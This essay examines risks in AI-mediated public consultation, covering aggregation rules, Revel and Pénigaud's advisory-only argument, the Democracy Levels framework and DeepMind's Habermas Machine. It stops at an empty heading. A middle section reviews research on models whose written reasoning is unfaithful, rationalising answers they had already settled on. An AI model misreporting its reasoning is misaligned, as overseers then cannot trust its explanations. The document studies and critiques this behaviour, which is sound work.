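# Post-rationalisation and gradual disempowerment as risks of AI-mediated democratic processes

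## AI tools in public deliberation and two ways they can go wrong

AI-mediated deliberation is public discussion or consultation in which software gathers, sorts, summarises or combines what people say. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* draws on fifty cases from 22 countries. In one, the council in Cambridge, England, used an AI tool to analyse residents' comments on neighbourhood design and estimated that this halved the time its staff spent on analysis. In another, the Chilean Senate brought 514 people together online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare, with an automated facilitator allocating speaking time. The OECD classes 32 of the fifty cases as pilots or ad hoc projects. Some systems also produce a collective statement, a text that a machine writes or selects and that its operators present as the view of a group.

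In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) are hopeful about AI tools for public deliberation but warn of two dangers. Post-rationalisation means presenting public input as the reason for a decision that officials made before receiving that input, or regardless of it. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of people's power to influence the institutions that govern them. It involves no single moment of takeover and can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

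### What consultation and deliberation are for

In a public consultation, a public body defines an issue and asks people for their views, experiences and ideas. Deliberation demands more of participants. For a citizens' assembly, organisers select members by lottery to mirror the population, and the members learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The OECD counts both as citizen participation.

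Governments have several reasons to involve citizens in decisions. According to the OECD's 2022 guidelines, citizens know things officials do not, participation can give a hearing to groups who rarely get one, and people accept hard choices more readily when they can follow and influence how those choices are made. The last reason poses a difficulty, because a government can gain acceptance by only appearing to listen, whereas it must actually listen to gain information.

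In a 2023 OECD survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, a smaller share than two years earlier. These doubts don't make the consultations shams, since a government can have good reasons for rejecting what it hears. The British government's *Consultation Principles 2018* tells departments to consult while a policy is still "at a formative stage", and not to ask about issues "on which you already have a final view". But departments can easily hide a final view, so outsiders have difficulty telling whether they have followed this guidance.

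Much depends on whether the result is binding or advisory. A binding result settles the decision, while an advisory one informs people who remain free to decide otherwise. Revel and Pénigaud argue that AI-made collective judgements should never be binding, and the OECD likewise assumes that decisions stay with elected representatives. But advisory arrangements vary widely. Some require officials to say publicly what they accept, what they reject and why. Without this duty to respond, an authority can easily engage in selective uptake, adopting the proposals that suit it and dropping the rest.

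Post-rationalisation is mainly a risk of advisory use, because officials who must follow the result have less room to substitute their own decision, though they can still rig the question. Disempowerment is most direct under binding use, but it can also happen under advisory use. The OECD describes "automation bias", the tendency of civil servants to accept a system's output without checking it. If officials stop reading the responses and read only the summary, the summary in practice replaces what the public said. Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply the idea of gradual disempowerment far more broadly, to the economy and culture as well as the state.

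### From a question to a decision

Public deliberation involves seven steps. Someone sets the question, chooses whom to ask, collects text or votes, groups or summarises the material, applies a rule that turns many views into one result, publishes that result and makes the decision. People make consequential choices at every step and can use software in almost all of them.

The authority running a consultation frames the issue, and an option missing from the list can't win. Revel and Pénigaud observe that citizens' assemblies also tend to inherit their questions ready-made and have struggled to redefine them. An official AI tool that informs the public about an issue can also frame it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) raises the possibility that an agency would design its system to play up the benefits of the outcome it prefers, play down the costs and describe the alternatives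 uncharitably.

The result of a public deliberation also depends on who is counted. Assemblies try to mirror the population, although typically only 8 to 13% of the people invited accept. Open consultations accept responses from anyone, so some may come from bots. In October 2023 the British government consulted on tobacco and vaping restrictions. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* describes research finding that 90,835 of the 118,756 submissions were machine-generated, and that all but two of those opposed restricting disposable vapes. Officials had noticed the duplicated wording and the small cluster of internet addresses, and excluded the fake submissions. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported restrictions. If every submission had been counted, support would have been just under 20%. Excluding bots is easy to justify, but that single decision about eligibility changed the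 headline figure by about 60 percentage points.

How organisers collect views matters too. An opinion poll offers fixed answers, while on Polis, an online platform, participants write short statements and mark other people's with agree, disagree or pass. Software then groups participants with similar voting patterns into clusters and looks for statements that people in different clusters agree with. Most people vote on only a few statements, so many votes are missing. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, predicts the missing votes with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%. Its results therefore include some guesses about what participants would have said.

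Governments most often use AI in public deliberation to group and summarise contributions. The OECD lists "sense-making", the automated analysis of large amounts of text, among the most widespread applications, together with translation and chatbots that help participants. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) identifies four jobs that researchers have given language models in democratic processes: summarising contributions, aggregating opinions, facilitating discussion and representing individuals by predicting their views. (An AI stand-in is an AI agent that states views or takes part in a discussion on behalf of a real or simulated citizen.) The paper's discussion also shows that the line between the first two jobs is blurred. Summarising requires selecting views and grouping similar ones, so writing a summary short enough to contain one conclusion already involves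 making a collective choice. A fluent summary can also appear comprehensive while leaving out marginalised views, which *Designing for Constructive Civic Communication* (2025) describes as a false consensus.

Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle tried four ways of having AI analyse the same 63 United Nations documents. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that they found no technical criterion for choosing among the methods. This suggests that an expert could not tell officials which method is correct. The choice involves trade-offs between speed, cost, depth and oversight, and someone has to decide which matters most.

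The aggregation rule, which comes next, turns many individual views or rankings into one result. Some systems have an explicit rule. For example, the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, predicts how each participant would rank several draft statements and combines the predicted rankings with a formal voting method. A language model that only receives comments and writes "the group's view" has no stated rule, though it still has to weigh the comments somehow.

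What is published determines what outsiders can check afterwards. Traceability means that a finding can be followed back to the contributions it rests on, and contestability means that the people affected can challenge a result and have it changed. A summary published without the underlying responses offers little traceability or contestability.

### Two worked examples

Revel and Pénigaud give two small examples, both in footnotes, that show how much turns on the choice of aggregation rule.

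Seven people rank three options, a, b and c. Four prefer a, then b, then c; two prefer b, then c, then a; and one prefers c, then b, then a. If only first choices count, a wins with four of the seven. The Borda count instead gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a, b, c | 8 | 4 | 0 |
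| 2 | b, c, a | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Now b wins, by nine points to eight. There is a case for each result. An outright majority likes a best, but three of the seven put a last and nobody puts b last. b overtakes a once a second place is worth more than two-fifths of a first, and Borda sets it at half. The winner also depends on which options are on the ballot. If c, which has no chance of winning, is taken off the ballot and everyone's preferences stay the same, a beats b even under Borda, by four points to three.

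In the other example, statement A has the support of 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, while statement B has the support of 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. If the parties are equal in size, average support is 45% for A and 32.5% for B, so A wins. A "bridging" rule ranks each statement by its support in the group that likes it least. Under that rule, A scores 10 and B scores 30, so B wins. Polis and Remesh both use rules of this general kind. The average also depends on who is recruited, because A stays ahead only while Democrats make up more than a third of the participants.

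Revel and Pénigaud argue that bridging is not necessarily fairer than averaging. They imagine 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, each party united on its own positions, except that one Democrat and one Republican agree on a couple of issues. Taken literally, the bridging rule ranks that pair's shared view, with 1% support in each party, above a statement that every Democrat backs and every Republican rejects, even though hardly anyone would call the pair's view representative.

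### What the choice of rule lets an operator do

An operator who sees the ballots before choosing the rule can sometimes pick the winner, even though every ballot in these examples is genuine and every sum is correct. An official who had settled on statement B months earlier could run the consultation, look at the figures, adopt the bridging rule and defend it on the respectable ground that it helps overcome division. But no points system that gives more for a higher place would make c win in the first example, and when nearly everyone agrees, reasonable rules produce the same winner. An operator has the most freedom when opinion is split, which is also when an official gains most from being able to say that the public chose the result.

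If nobody specifies a rule for combining people's preferences, a language model that recommends an option is still making that choice. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three models two users' ratings of five options. In the main cases, one option had the highest combined rating and another was best for whichever user was less satisfied. With no rule specified, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98% of cases, usually without first asking how to weigh the two users. On the synthetic ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest combined rating 95.5% of the time, compared with 59.2% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Repeating an identical request changed the answer in 8 to 20% of cases, depending on the model.

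Inability doesn't explain this, because in a separate test all three models applied either rule without error when told which to use. When the users said they wanted to settle the trade-off themselves, the models almost always laid out the alternatives and asked them to choose. The experiment involved two people and a grid of numbers, so its percentages shouldn't be generalised to a national consultation. But a consultation probably faces the same procedural risk. If nobody specifies the rule, the choice of model may determine it, and officials may not notice that a choice was made.

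The same freedom exists one step earlier, before there are any ballots, when software sorts text into categories. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, varying the wording of the instructions, and then used the labels to test hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, at least one combination of model and wording produced a statistically significant one. Where a real difference did exist, they could reverse its direction in 68.3% of cases. It would be almost impossible to tell from the finished analysis whether a researcher had picked the configuration for its result. Officials who count themes in consultation responses are not usually testing hypotheses, and newer models may label more accurately, so these rates don't carry over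 directly. But an official could do much the same thing by trying several models or prompts and keeping the most convenient summary.

A published result, then, says little about whether anyone steered it. Five questions about the process behind it say more:

1. Who set the question, and who ruled options out before the public saw them?
2. What did the machine do? Translating comments leaves less room for steering than summarising them, and summarising less than writing a collective statement or speaking for absent people.
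3. Can an outsider trace the result back to what people said?
4. What did officials have to do with the result: follow it, answer it publicly, or nothing?
5. What evidence shows whether the decision came first? Dated drafts and earlier public commitments are useful here. A match between the decision and public opinion is weak evidence either way, because officials may have persuaded themselves, been persuaded, or agreed with the public all along.

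## The argument that AI-made collective judgements should advise and never bind

In their 2025 working paper *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud argue that an AI-made judgement may put pressure on a political decision, or "bend" it, but should never settle it. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists the paper under its later title, *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*.

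They illustrate the alternative with *Franchise*, a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov. A computer called Multivac takes in everything humanity has produced, interviews one citizen, and decides who will run the country for the next year. If a machine could do this well, why shouldn't it replace the vote?

### The AI Reflector

Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool called the AI Reflector. At a minimum, it works in two steps. First, each person privately writes an answer to an open-ended question, while a language model prompts them to think further and offers facts, counter-arguments or other people's testimony where these would help. Then a model reads all the answers and writes a collective statement. The statement could describe a small area of agreement, the disagreements that remain, and the reasons and emotions behind each position; it doesn't have to report a consensus.

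An AI Reflector may work without an explicit aggregation rule or the predicted scores that systems such as the Habermas Machine rely on. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that a grid of scores can represent a debate, because it records how much people like a sentence but not why. They also mention a result from Generative Social Choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023. This method produces a short list of statements, with a proof that no large like-minded group goes unrepresented. Roughly, if 100 people get five statements, any 20 who share a view are entitled to one that reflects it. Yet participants liked statements from the full method about as much as those a model wrote directly, without any of its steps.

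That is weak evidence that the machinery is unnecessary, since people can like a statement without knowing whose views it omits. Dropping the explicit rule removes the proof and the chance to inspect the predicted scores to find out why a statement won. In their comparison of six kinds of tool, Revel and Pénigaud rate polling as interpretable, the Habermas Machine as "somewhat" interpretable and the AI Reflector as not interpretable. They are therefore recommending the most opaque of the six, a choice that is much easier to defend if the tool's output never binds anyone.

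The same comparison lists the amount of framing in an AI Reflector as "none", which seems too generous. Someone still writes the opening question, picks the model and gives it instructions, and the model offers only some of the possible counter-arguments in the first step. Revel and Pénigaud cite studies that found left-wing political bias in language models, and they leave open whether this bias carries over into summaries. However, people who can write whatever they like can reject the official framing of a problem, and Revel and Pénigaud expect this to help grassroots groups more than state consultations.

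### Why there is no collective will to discover

Revel and Pénigaud deny that the people have a will that exists independently of any method of asking about it. If such a will existed, a sufficiently accurate instrument for measuring it would have a good claim to settle political questions. Part of their case is that defensible aggregation rules can pick different winners from the same ballots, as in the seven-voter example. Even simple majority rule can produce a cycle, a problem known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose one voter ranks three options a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. If a chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote always wins, so the chair can decide the result by choosing the order of the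 votes.

The way an authority asks a question also affects the answer. A secret ballot, which protects voters from pressure, can produce a different result from a public one, which makes them accountable for their votes. It isn't obvious which result better shows what people really want. Political theorists have also never agreed on what the "general will" is.

Revel and Pénigaud say a good method can produce a "reasonable representation", an interpretation that can be wrong but isn't arbitrary, because it responds to real changes in opinion. They compare it to a compass, which shows a direction and leaves the traveller to choose the route, rather than to a geodetic marker, the fixed point that surveyors measure from. They also have a political reason for preferring the compass. A ruler who could claim to embody the people's will perfectly could silence opponents in the name of a will that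 they supposedly share. Following the political theorist Bernard Manin, they think representative government needs a gap between the people and whoever speaks for them, so that there is room to object.

None of this is enough to rule out binding use, because an election result also depends on its procedure and still binds everyone. Revel and Pénigaud raise this objection themselves. The case against binding AI judgements therefore has to rest on something that voting has and language models lack.

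### Consent and equal control

They argue that political power is legitimate only if people give informed consent to the rules that transfer it. Everyone must be able to see those rules and know that everyone else can see them too. "One person, one vote" meets this standard, but a language model that turns thousands of paragraphs into a verdict does not, because people can't commit themselves to something they don't understand.

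Taken literally, this argument would also count against much of ordinary democracy. Few voters in proportional systems could explain the formula that turns their votes into seats. But anyone with the ballots and the formula can repeat the calculation and get the same answer, and parties and journalists can do this for everyone else. I think a weaker version of the argument still holds, in which the rule can be complicated but outsiders must be able to repeat the count. Nobody can check a language model's summary this way, because there is no single correct summary of the comments. Even the same model may give a different answer when run again, as Du found by repeating identical requests.

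The demand for equal control comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that citizens of a democratic state must share equally in a system of collective control. Revel and Pénigaud object that nobody can verify that a model gave every contribution equal weight, even if its operators intended it to. Researchers can partly test for equal weighting. Revel and Pénigaud suggest writing sets of contributions with a known imbalance and checking whether the output over-represents the majority. A tester could also shuffle the contributions and check whether the summary changes, since their order should not affect it, just as order does not affect a count of ballots.

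Such tests measure how a system behaves on average, so a particular participant can't learn from them whether the model ignored her paragraph. Someone also has to be able to run them, and Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-augmented deliberation.

Revel and Pénigaud concede that majority rule gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't guarantee equal consideration of their interests. A permanent minority can vote every time and never change a result. A model might do better by giving weight to the minority's reasons, and Revel and Pénigaud leave open whether developers should train models to do this. But the developer would then decide how much weight the minority deserves, which is hard to reconcile with equal control.

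### Whether a model can answer for its reasons

Journalists, courts and voters can question an official about a decision, compare her answer with what she said last year, and sometimes remove her. Revel and Pénigaud argue that language models offer no comparable accountability. They borrow from Christian List and Pettit the idea of a "conversable" agent, one that maintains a coherent enough picture of itself for others to know what to expect, as companies, churches and unions can. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything, so its justifications don't reliably explain its output. Revel and Pénigaud consider letting participants ask the system to trace a collective statement back to individual contributions, but conclude that this kind of accountability would be "highly precarious".

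Researchers have since produced a good deal of evidence on this point, most of it about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Such reasoning is "faithful" if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes one kind of unfaithfulness, "post-hoc reasoning", in which the model constructs steps to rationalise a predetermined answer. This is very close to post-rationalisation, with a model in place of the official.

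*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) uses a common test, which is to plant a cue in the prompt that changes the model's answer and then check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the cue. The cue might be a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option and its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning seems to have left out the real cause.

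Researchers have also found post-rationalisation in prompts with no planted bias. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined 15 frontier models and found signs that a question's template often biased them towards an answer, which they then argued for. Differences in which facts a model recalled could produce a similar pattern, but several lines of evidence pointed to rationalisation.

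The most direct evidence comes from inside the models. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On some reasoning tasks, the probe could identify the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers then pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, and this changed the answer far more than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In a public consultation, the equivalent would be roughly a dated record showing that officials had made their decision before the first response arrived.

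A careful reader can sometimes spot the problem without special tools. In an example from *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a model correctly stated in its reasoning that people learn skills through experience and that genetics determines height. Both statements supported option B, but the model answered D.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes an evaluation by Young of 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. How a model was trained predicted its score better than its size did, so a public body can't assume that the largest model's explanations are sound. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and Arcuschin, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that written reasoning is frequently unfaithful. It also reports that about 21.7%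 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought relied on it as an explanation.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to some of this evidence. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the planted hint, and that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Searching the text for the professor is therefore a crude test. The supporting experiments used fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but the logical point doesn't depend on size. The objection doesn't affect the evidence from probes, which doesn't rely on what the reasoning mentions.

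A better test is to change whatever the model described as decisive and see whether its answer changes accordingly. *Position* (2026) proposes both measuring models with such tests and training models to pass them. In a consultation, a system might explain that it put flooding first because many residents had raised it. An auditor could remove the comments about flooding and run the system again. If flooding still came first, the explanation was wrong.

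These studies mostly use questions with short answers, so their failure rates don't carry over to summaries of public comments. They do support the claim Revel and Pénigaud need, that a model's account of how it produced an output isn't good evidence of how it did so until someone has tested that account.

Supporters of this argument would object to binding AI judgements even if the explanations were perfectly faithful, because their objection is ultimately about responsibility. They accept that people also give self-serving reasons, but a minister who does so is morally responsible and can lose her job, while nothing equivalent can happen to a model. Referendums also bind people without anyone having to answer for the reasons behind a vote, but a referendum doesn't claim to be reasoned. An AI-written judgement gives reasons as a court does, but there is no judge to hold responsible for them.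 It also combines people's opinions, and no recount can check the result as it could in an election. If the judgement is only advisory, the public can at least blame the official who decides to act on it.

### Deference to a supposedly superior judge

Revel and Pénigaud would object to giving an AI system binding power even if engineers solved these problems and the system interpreted people's wishes better than any parliament. They see this as a new form of epistocracy, the rule of those who know best. They argue that legitimate authority is conditional because citizens grant it and can withdraw it. If people believe a system is superintelligent, nobody will feel qualified to contradict it, and its authority becomes unconditional in practice. Citizens would also stop seeing themselves as people whose claims count in their own right, and Revel and Pénigaud regard seeing oneself this way as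 part of the basis of self-respect.

Unlike the worry about opacity, this worry grows as models improve. It also applies to advisory use, because a council may have the right to overrule a system but never dare to do it. Binding authority, meanwhile, can have limits, such as an expiry date or a power of repeal. I therefore read this as an argument against overreliance in general, with binding use as the most serious case. Revel and Pénigaud suggest that first-hand experience of models' mistakes might keep people alert. If so, this protection will weaken as mistakes become rarer.

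DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* offers a more practical standard, judging a process by whether it leaves participants, facilitators and institutions more capable than they were at the start. A purely advisory process could still fail this test.

### How the paper treats the two dangers

Revel and Pénigaud warn against "post-rationalizing political outcomes" in their abstract, but discuss this danger only in a short passage near the end of the paper. They write that motivated leaders might exploit what AI Reflectors reveal "to adapt and post-rationalize their platforms". They add that malicious actors might hack a system to steer it towards a predetermined agenda, and ask how to ensure wide access and independent model providers. They don't explain how post-rationalisation works, give an example of it or suggest how to detect it. The announcement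 of Revel's November 2025 seminar, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2025), also lists the danger without elaborating.

The passage also conflates post-rationalisation, in which a party keeps its platform and searches the results for supporting quotations, with responsiveness, in which a party adapts its platform after learning what voters want. Responsiveness is usually good in a democracy.

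A bigger problem is that Revel and Pénigaud's main recommendation does nothing to prevent post-rationalisation and may make it easier, since the risk lies mainly in advisory use. The paper takes the beginnings of an answer from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In his account of democracy, informal public debate brings problems and arguments to light, and formal institutions make decisions and justify them publicly. Public debate supplies reasons that those in power can use for their own ends but "cannot ignore". But Revel and Pénigaud don't say what would stop an official from ignoring those reasons.

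They also use "gradual disempowerment" more narrowly than Kulveit and colleagues do. They worry that people will come to mistake a system's output for their own settled will, and eventually let the system decide for them. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a wider loss of influence, which could happen even if no government ever ran an AI consultation.

### The case for transferring power

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite concern, that public processes often have too little power. Its Democracy Levels framework grades how much decision-making power has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or regulator that can decide alone, to a democratic process. A democratic process here is one with a kind of equality among participants at an essential stage. The paper illustrates the levels with a single decision, on the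 rules for how AI systems may persuade people.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The authority writes the rules alone. |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The process produces recommendations, and the authority interprets them as it wishes. |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The process writes the rules. They take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. |
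| L3 | Makes the decision | The rules take effect and the authority has no veto, unless a pre-established procedure finds them unfeasible. |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A set event, such as the planned deployment of a new model, triggers a binding process. |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run, under checks and balances. |

They also describe a hypothetical citizens' assembly on the same subject. The British government brings together 100 people, chosen by lottery, to deliberate for 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion. It promises to respond publicly, to present the recommendations to Parliament and, as far as possible, to implement those it accepts in principle. By the framework's definitions, the assembly is still at L1, because the government chooses the topic and decides which recommendations to accept. To reach L2, the assembly would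 have to write rules that officials could implement directly, and the government would have to publish its grounds for a veto before the assembly met.

This step matters a great deal for post-rationalisation. At L1 an authority can consult when it suits, set the question, and come up with reasons for rejecting the answer after seeing it. At L2 it loses the last of these freedoms, and at L4 it also loses the choice of timing. Ovadya and colleagues say the framework can expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are, but they don't present the levels as a defence against post-rationalisation.

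In its Collective Constitutional AI project, the AI company Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and evaluate principles for an AI system. It removed duplicates, changed the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles to train a publicly released model. Ovadya and colleagues place the project at about L1, and say it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had committed beforehand to criteria for editing and accepting the principles. Without such criteria, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company picked a principle because it was good or because it was convenient.

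A high level doesn't guarantee a good process. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at L4, but its designers never meant it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums aim to be representative but only inform the company's decisions. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess quality separately, asking, for example, whether participants are representative and well informed and whether the process can withstand manipulation. They warn that moving up the levels with a weak process risks "binding to a poorly made decision".

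They also don't say that every decision belongs at L5. They see the strongest case for transferring power where a decision burdens other people who can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. But they consider some transfer of power necessary to make a decision democratic, and advice alone doesn't transfer any.

### Binding an output or binding a process

Revel co-authored both papers, so she presumably sees no contradiction between them, and for the most part there isn't one. Revel and Pénigaud object to binding people to a judgement produced by a machine, while Ovadya and colleagues want authorities to bind themselves to decisions made by people, possibly with the help of AI.

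Ovadya and colleagues' assessment of the Habermas Machine, one of their examples, gives little support for binding use. They observe that its statements aren't policy documents and that officials couldn't implement them directly. Outsiders can't easily audit how it weighs opinions, and a participant with a very extreme opinion might have more influence than the others. Such a tool could contribute to an L3 process, but its output alone wouldn't meet even the L2 requirements.

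Revel and Pénigaud also point out that people who spend many weekends working together in an assembly become a group, which can claim its proposals as its own and take responsibility for them. When a model compiles a statement from private submissions, there is no such group to take responsibility for it. An assembly is therefore a much better candidate for binding power by Revel and Pénigaud's own standard of accountability.

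The difficult cases combine a model's work with a human vote. If a model drafts a text and an assembly then debates, amends and votes on it, most of the objections to binding use lose their force, because the members can judge the text and explain why they supported it, and anyone can recount the vote. But if a model first reduces 50,000 public submissions to ten options and the assembly chooses among those, the vote is just as easy to recount, yet it can't make up for the opaque selection because the members can't judge the options that the model left out.

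Some disagreement remains. Revel and Pénigaud write that AI-enabled participation can't be the sole basis for legitimising a policy, and that this limit applies to all AI-based democratic innovations. That seems to exclude an L3 assembly that relies heavily on AI, even if people cast every vote.

### Lafont's objection to shortcuts

The worry about blind deference also applies to citizens' assemblies that use no AI. Revel and Pénigaud draw on the philosopher Cristina Lafont, whose *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) opposes giving such assemblies binding power. An assembly's members resemble the wider population at first. They then hear experts, argue with one another and change their minds, as they are meant to, while everyone else's views stay the same. If the assembly's decision binds, most citizens must obey a small group that they didn't elect, without having worked through the reasons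 themselves. Lafont regards this as a shortcut around the slow work of persuading the public, and would rather have assemblies feed into public debate than replace it.

*AI and Democratic Publics* also criticises the emphasis on deliberation and selection by lottery for leading researchers to the wrong questions. It argues that they should study enduring democratic publics, how these publics shape collective behaviour, and how AI might affect them. An assembly that disbands after its final session isn't such a public, even if it deliberated well.

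Defenders of empowered assemblies can reply that citizens already defer to others. Few people have worked through the reasons for their parliament's decisions, and fewer know how an AI company decides what its models may do. Ovadya and colleagues recommend comparing a process with the status quo instead of an ideal, and for many decisions about AI the status quo is L0. They also argue that ordinary people with enough time and access to experts have handled similarly complex questions, and that democratic governance doesn't require everyone to be interested all the time. An authority can limit what an assembly decides and how long its decisions are binding, for instance to two years.

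Another reply is to bring more people into the deliberation. The political theorist Hélène Landemore describes a tension between deliberation and mass participation, both of which seem necessary for legitimacy, and asks whether AI could help large numbers of people deliberate well. If it could, fewer citizens would have to defer to a small group. But participants would rely on AI to connect and summarise what they said, which brings back the problems of opacity and equal treatment.

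The defenders' reply seems strongest to me where a company would otherwise decide alone, because the public has little control over the company anyway. It is weaker where an elected parliament could decide, because voters can remove their representatives but not an assembly that has already disbanded. L2 has a lot to recommend it in that case. Elected representatives keep the last word, as Lafont would want, but they can overrule the assembly only under a procedure or on grounds they announced before they knew its judgement.

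## The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator tested on thousands of people

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to write statements that people who disagree could all endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators slightly more often than not, and groups were less divided afterwards. No official had to act on the statements or respond to them, so these experiments can't show post-rationalisation. They are more useful for judging how much the operator of such a system could influence what a group appears to think.

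### From private opinions to a group statement

Groups usually had five members, who never spoke to one another. Each member had five minutes to write a private opinion, with reasons, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinions averaged 65 words.

A language model then read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A second, smaller model, the personalised reward model, used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the candidates. It had been trained on the rankings of earlier participants. Software combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule called the Schulze method, before any member had seen the candidates or voted. The winning statement was the machine's output.

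The machine repeated the process to produce several winning statements, and the members ranked these themselves. The same voting rule picked one statement from their rankings, and each member wrote a private critique of it. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the chosen statement to write revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. A full round took about 15 minutes.

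The group therefore chose between the finalists by real votes, but the system had selected those finalists using the reward model's predictions. Nobody in the group read most of the candidate statements.

### How the Schulze method picks a winner

The Schulze method compares statements in pairs, and a statement that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, as in the Condorcet paradox, the method uses the size of each majority to decide the winner.

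Suppose nine people rank three statements. A would lower the voting age to 16, B would lower it for local elections only, and C would keep it at 18.

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

A beats B by seven votes to two, B beats C by six to three, and C beats A by five to four. The method links these victories into chains, and a chain's strength is the winner's vote count in its weakest victory. The chain from A through B to C contains victories of seven and six, so its strength is six. C's direct victory over A has a strength of five, so A ranks ahead of C. A also ranks ahead of B, because A's direct victory has a strength of seven, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of five. A therefore wins, which in effect overrides the narrowest of the three majorities.

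The Schulze method also handles near-duplicates well, which matters because a language model can easily produce them. Suppose five of nine people prefer a compromise and four prefer a rival statement. If the model writes two almost identical versions of the compromise and its supporters split three to two between them, the rival wins a simple count of first choices. Under the Schulze method, each version beats the rival five to four in pairwise comparisons, so one of them wins.

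### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. These mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement that the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

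The human mediators were amateurs, so the result may not hold against professionals. A group of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The study therefore doesn't show that the machine represented people more faithfully, which matters more in a public consultation than how clear or informative the statements are.

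The critiques did affect the text. In the three main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64 to 68% of the time. People might simply favour whatever they read last, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which the machine received the critiques for some revised statements but not for others. Groups ranked the statements written with their critiques above those written without them.

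Agreement within groups also rose. The researchers measured it as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by an average of about eight points, the same as one person joining the larger side in every fifth discussion. In the first of the main experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, agreement didn't change.

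Most discussions began with a disagreement, and the researchers wanted to know whether the machine favoured the larger side. They used software that places a text on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", and estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The scale is rough, since the software's scores for people's opinions correlated at only 0.64 with the positions they reported. People still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29 to 32% of the discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%.

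Finally, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people representative of the British population. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, although the participants heard no experts and had no fact-finding phase. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five questions, but views on Brexit didn't change. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39% to 51%.

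### Where an operator could steer the result

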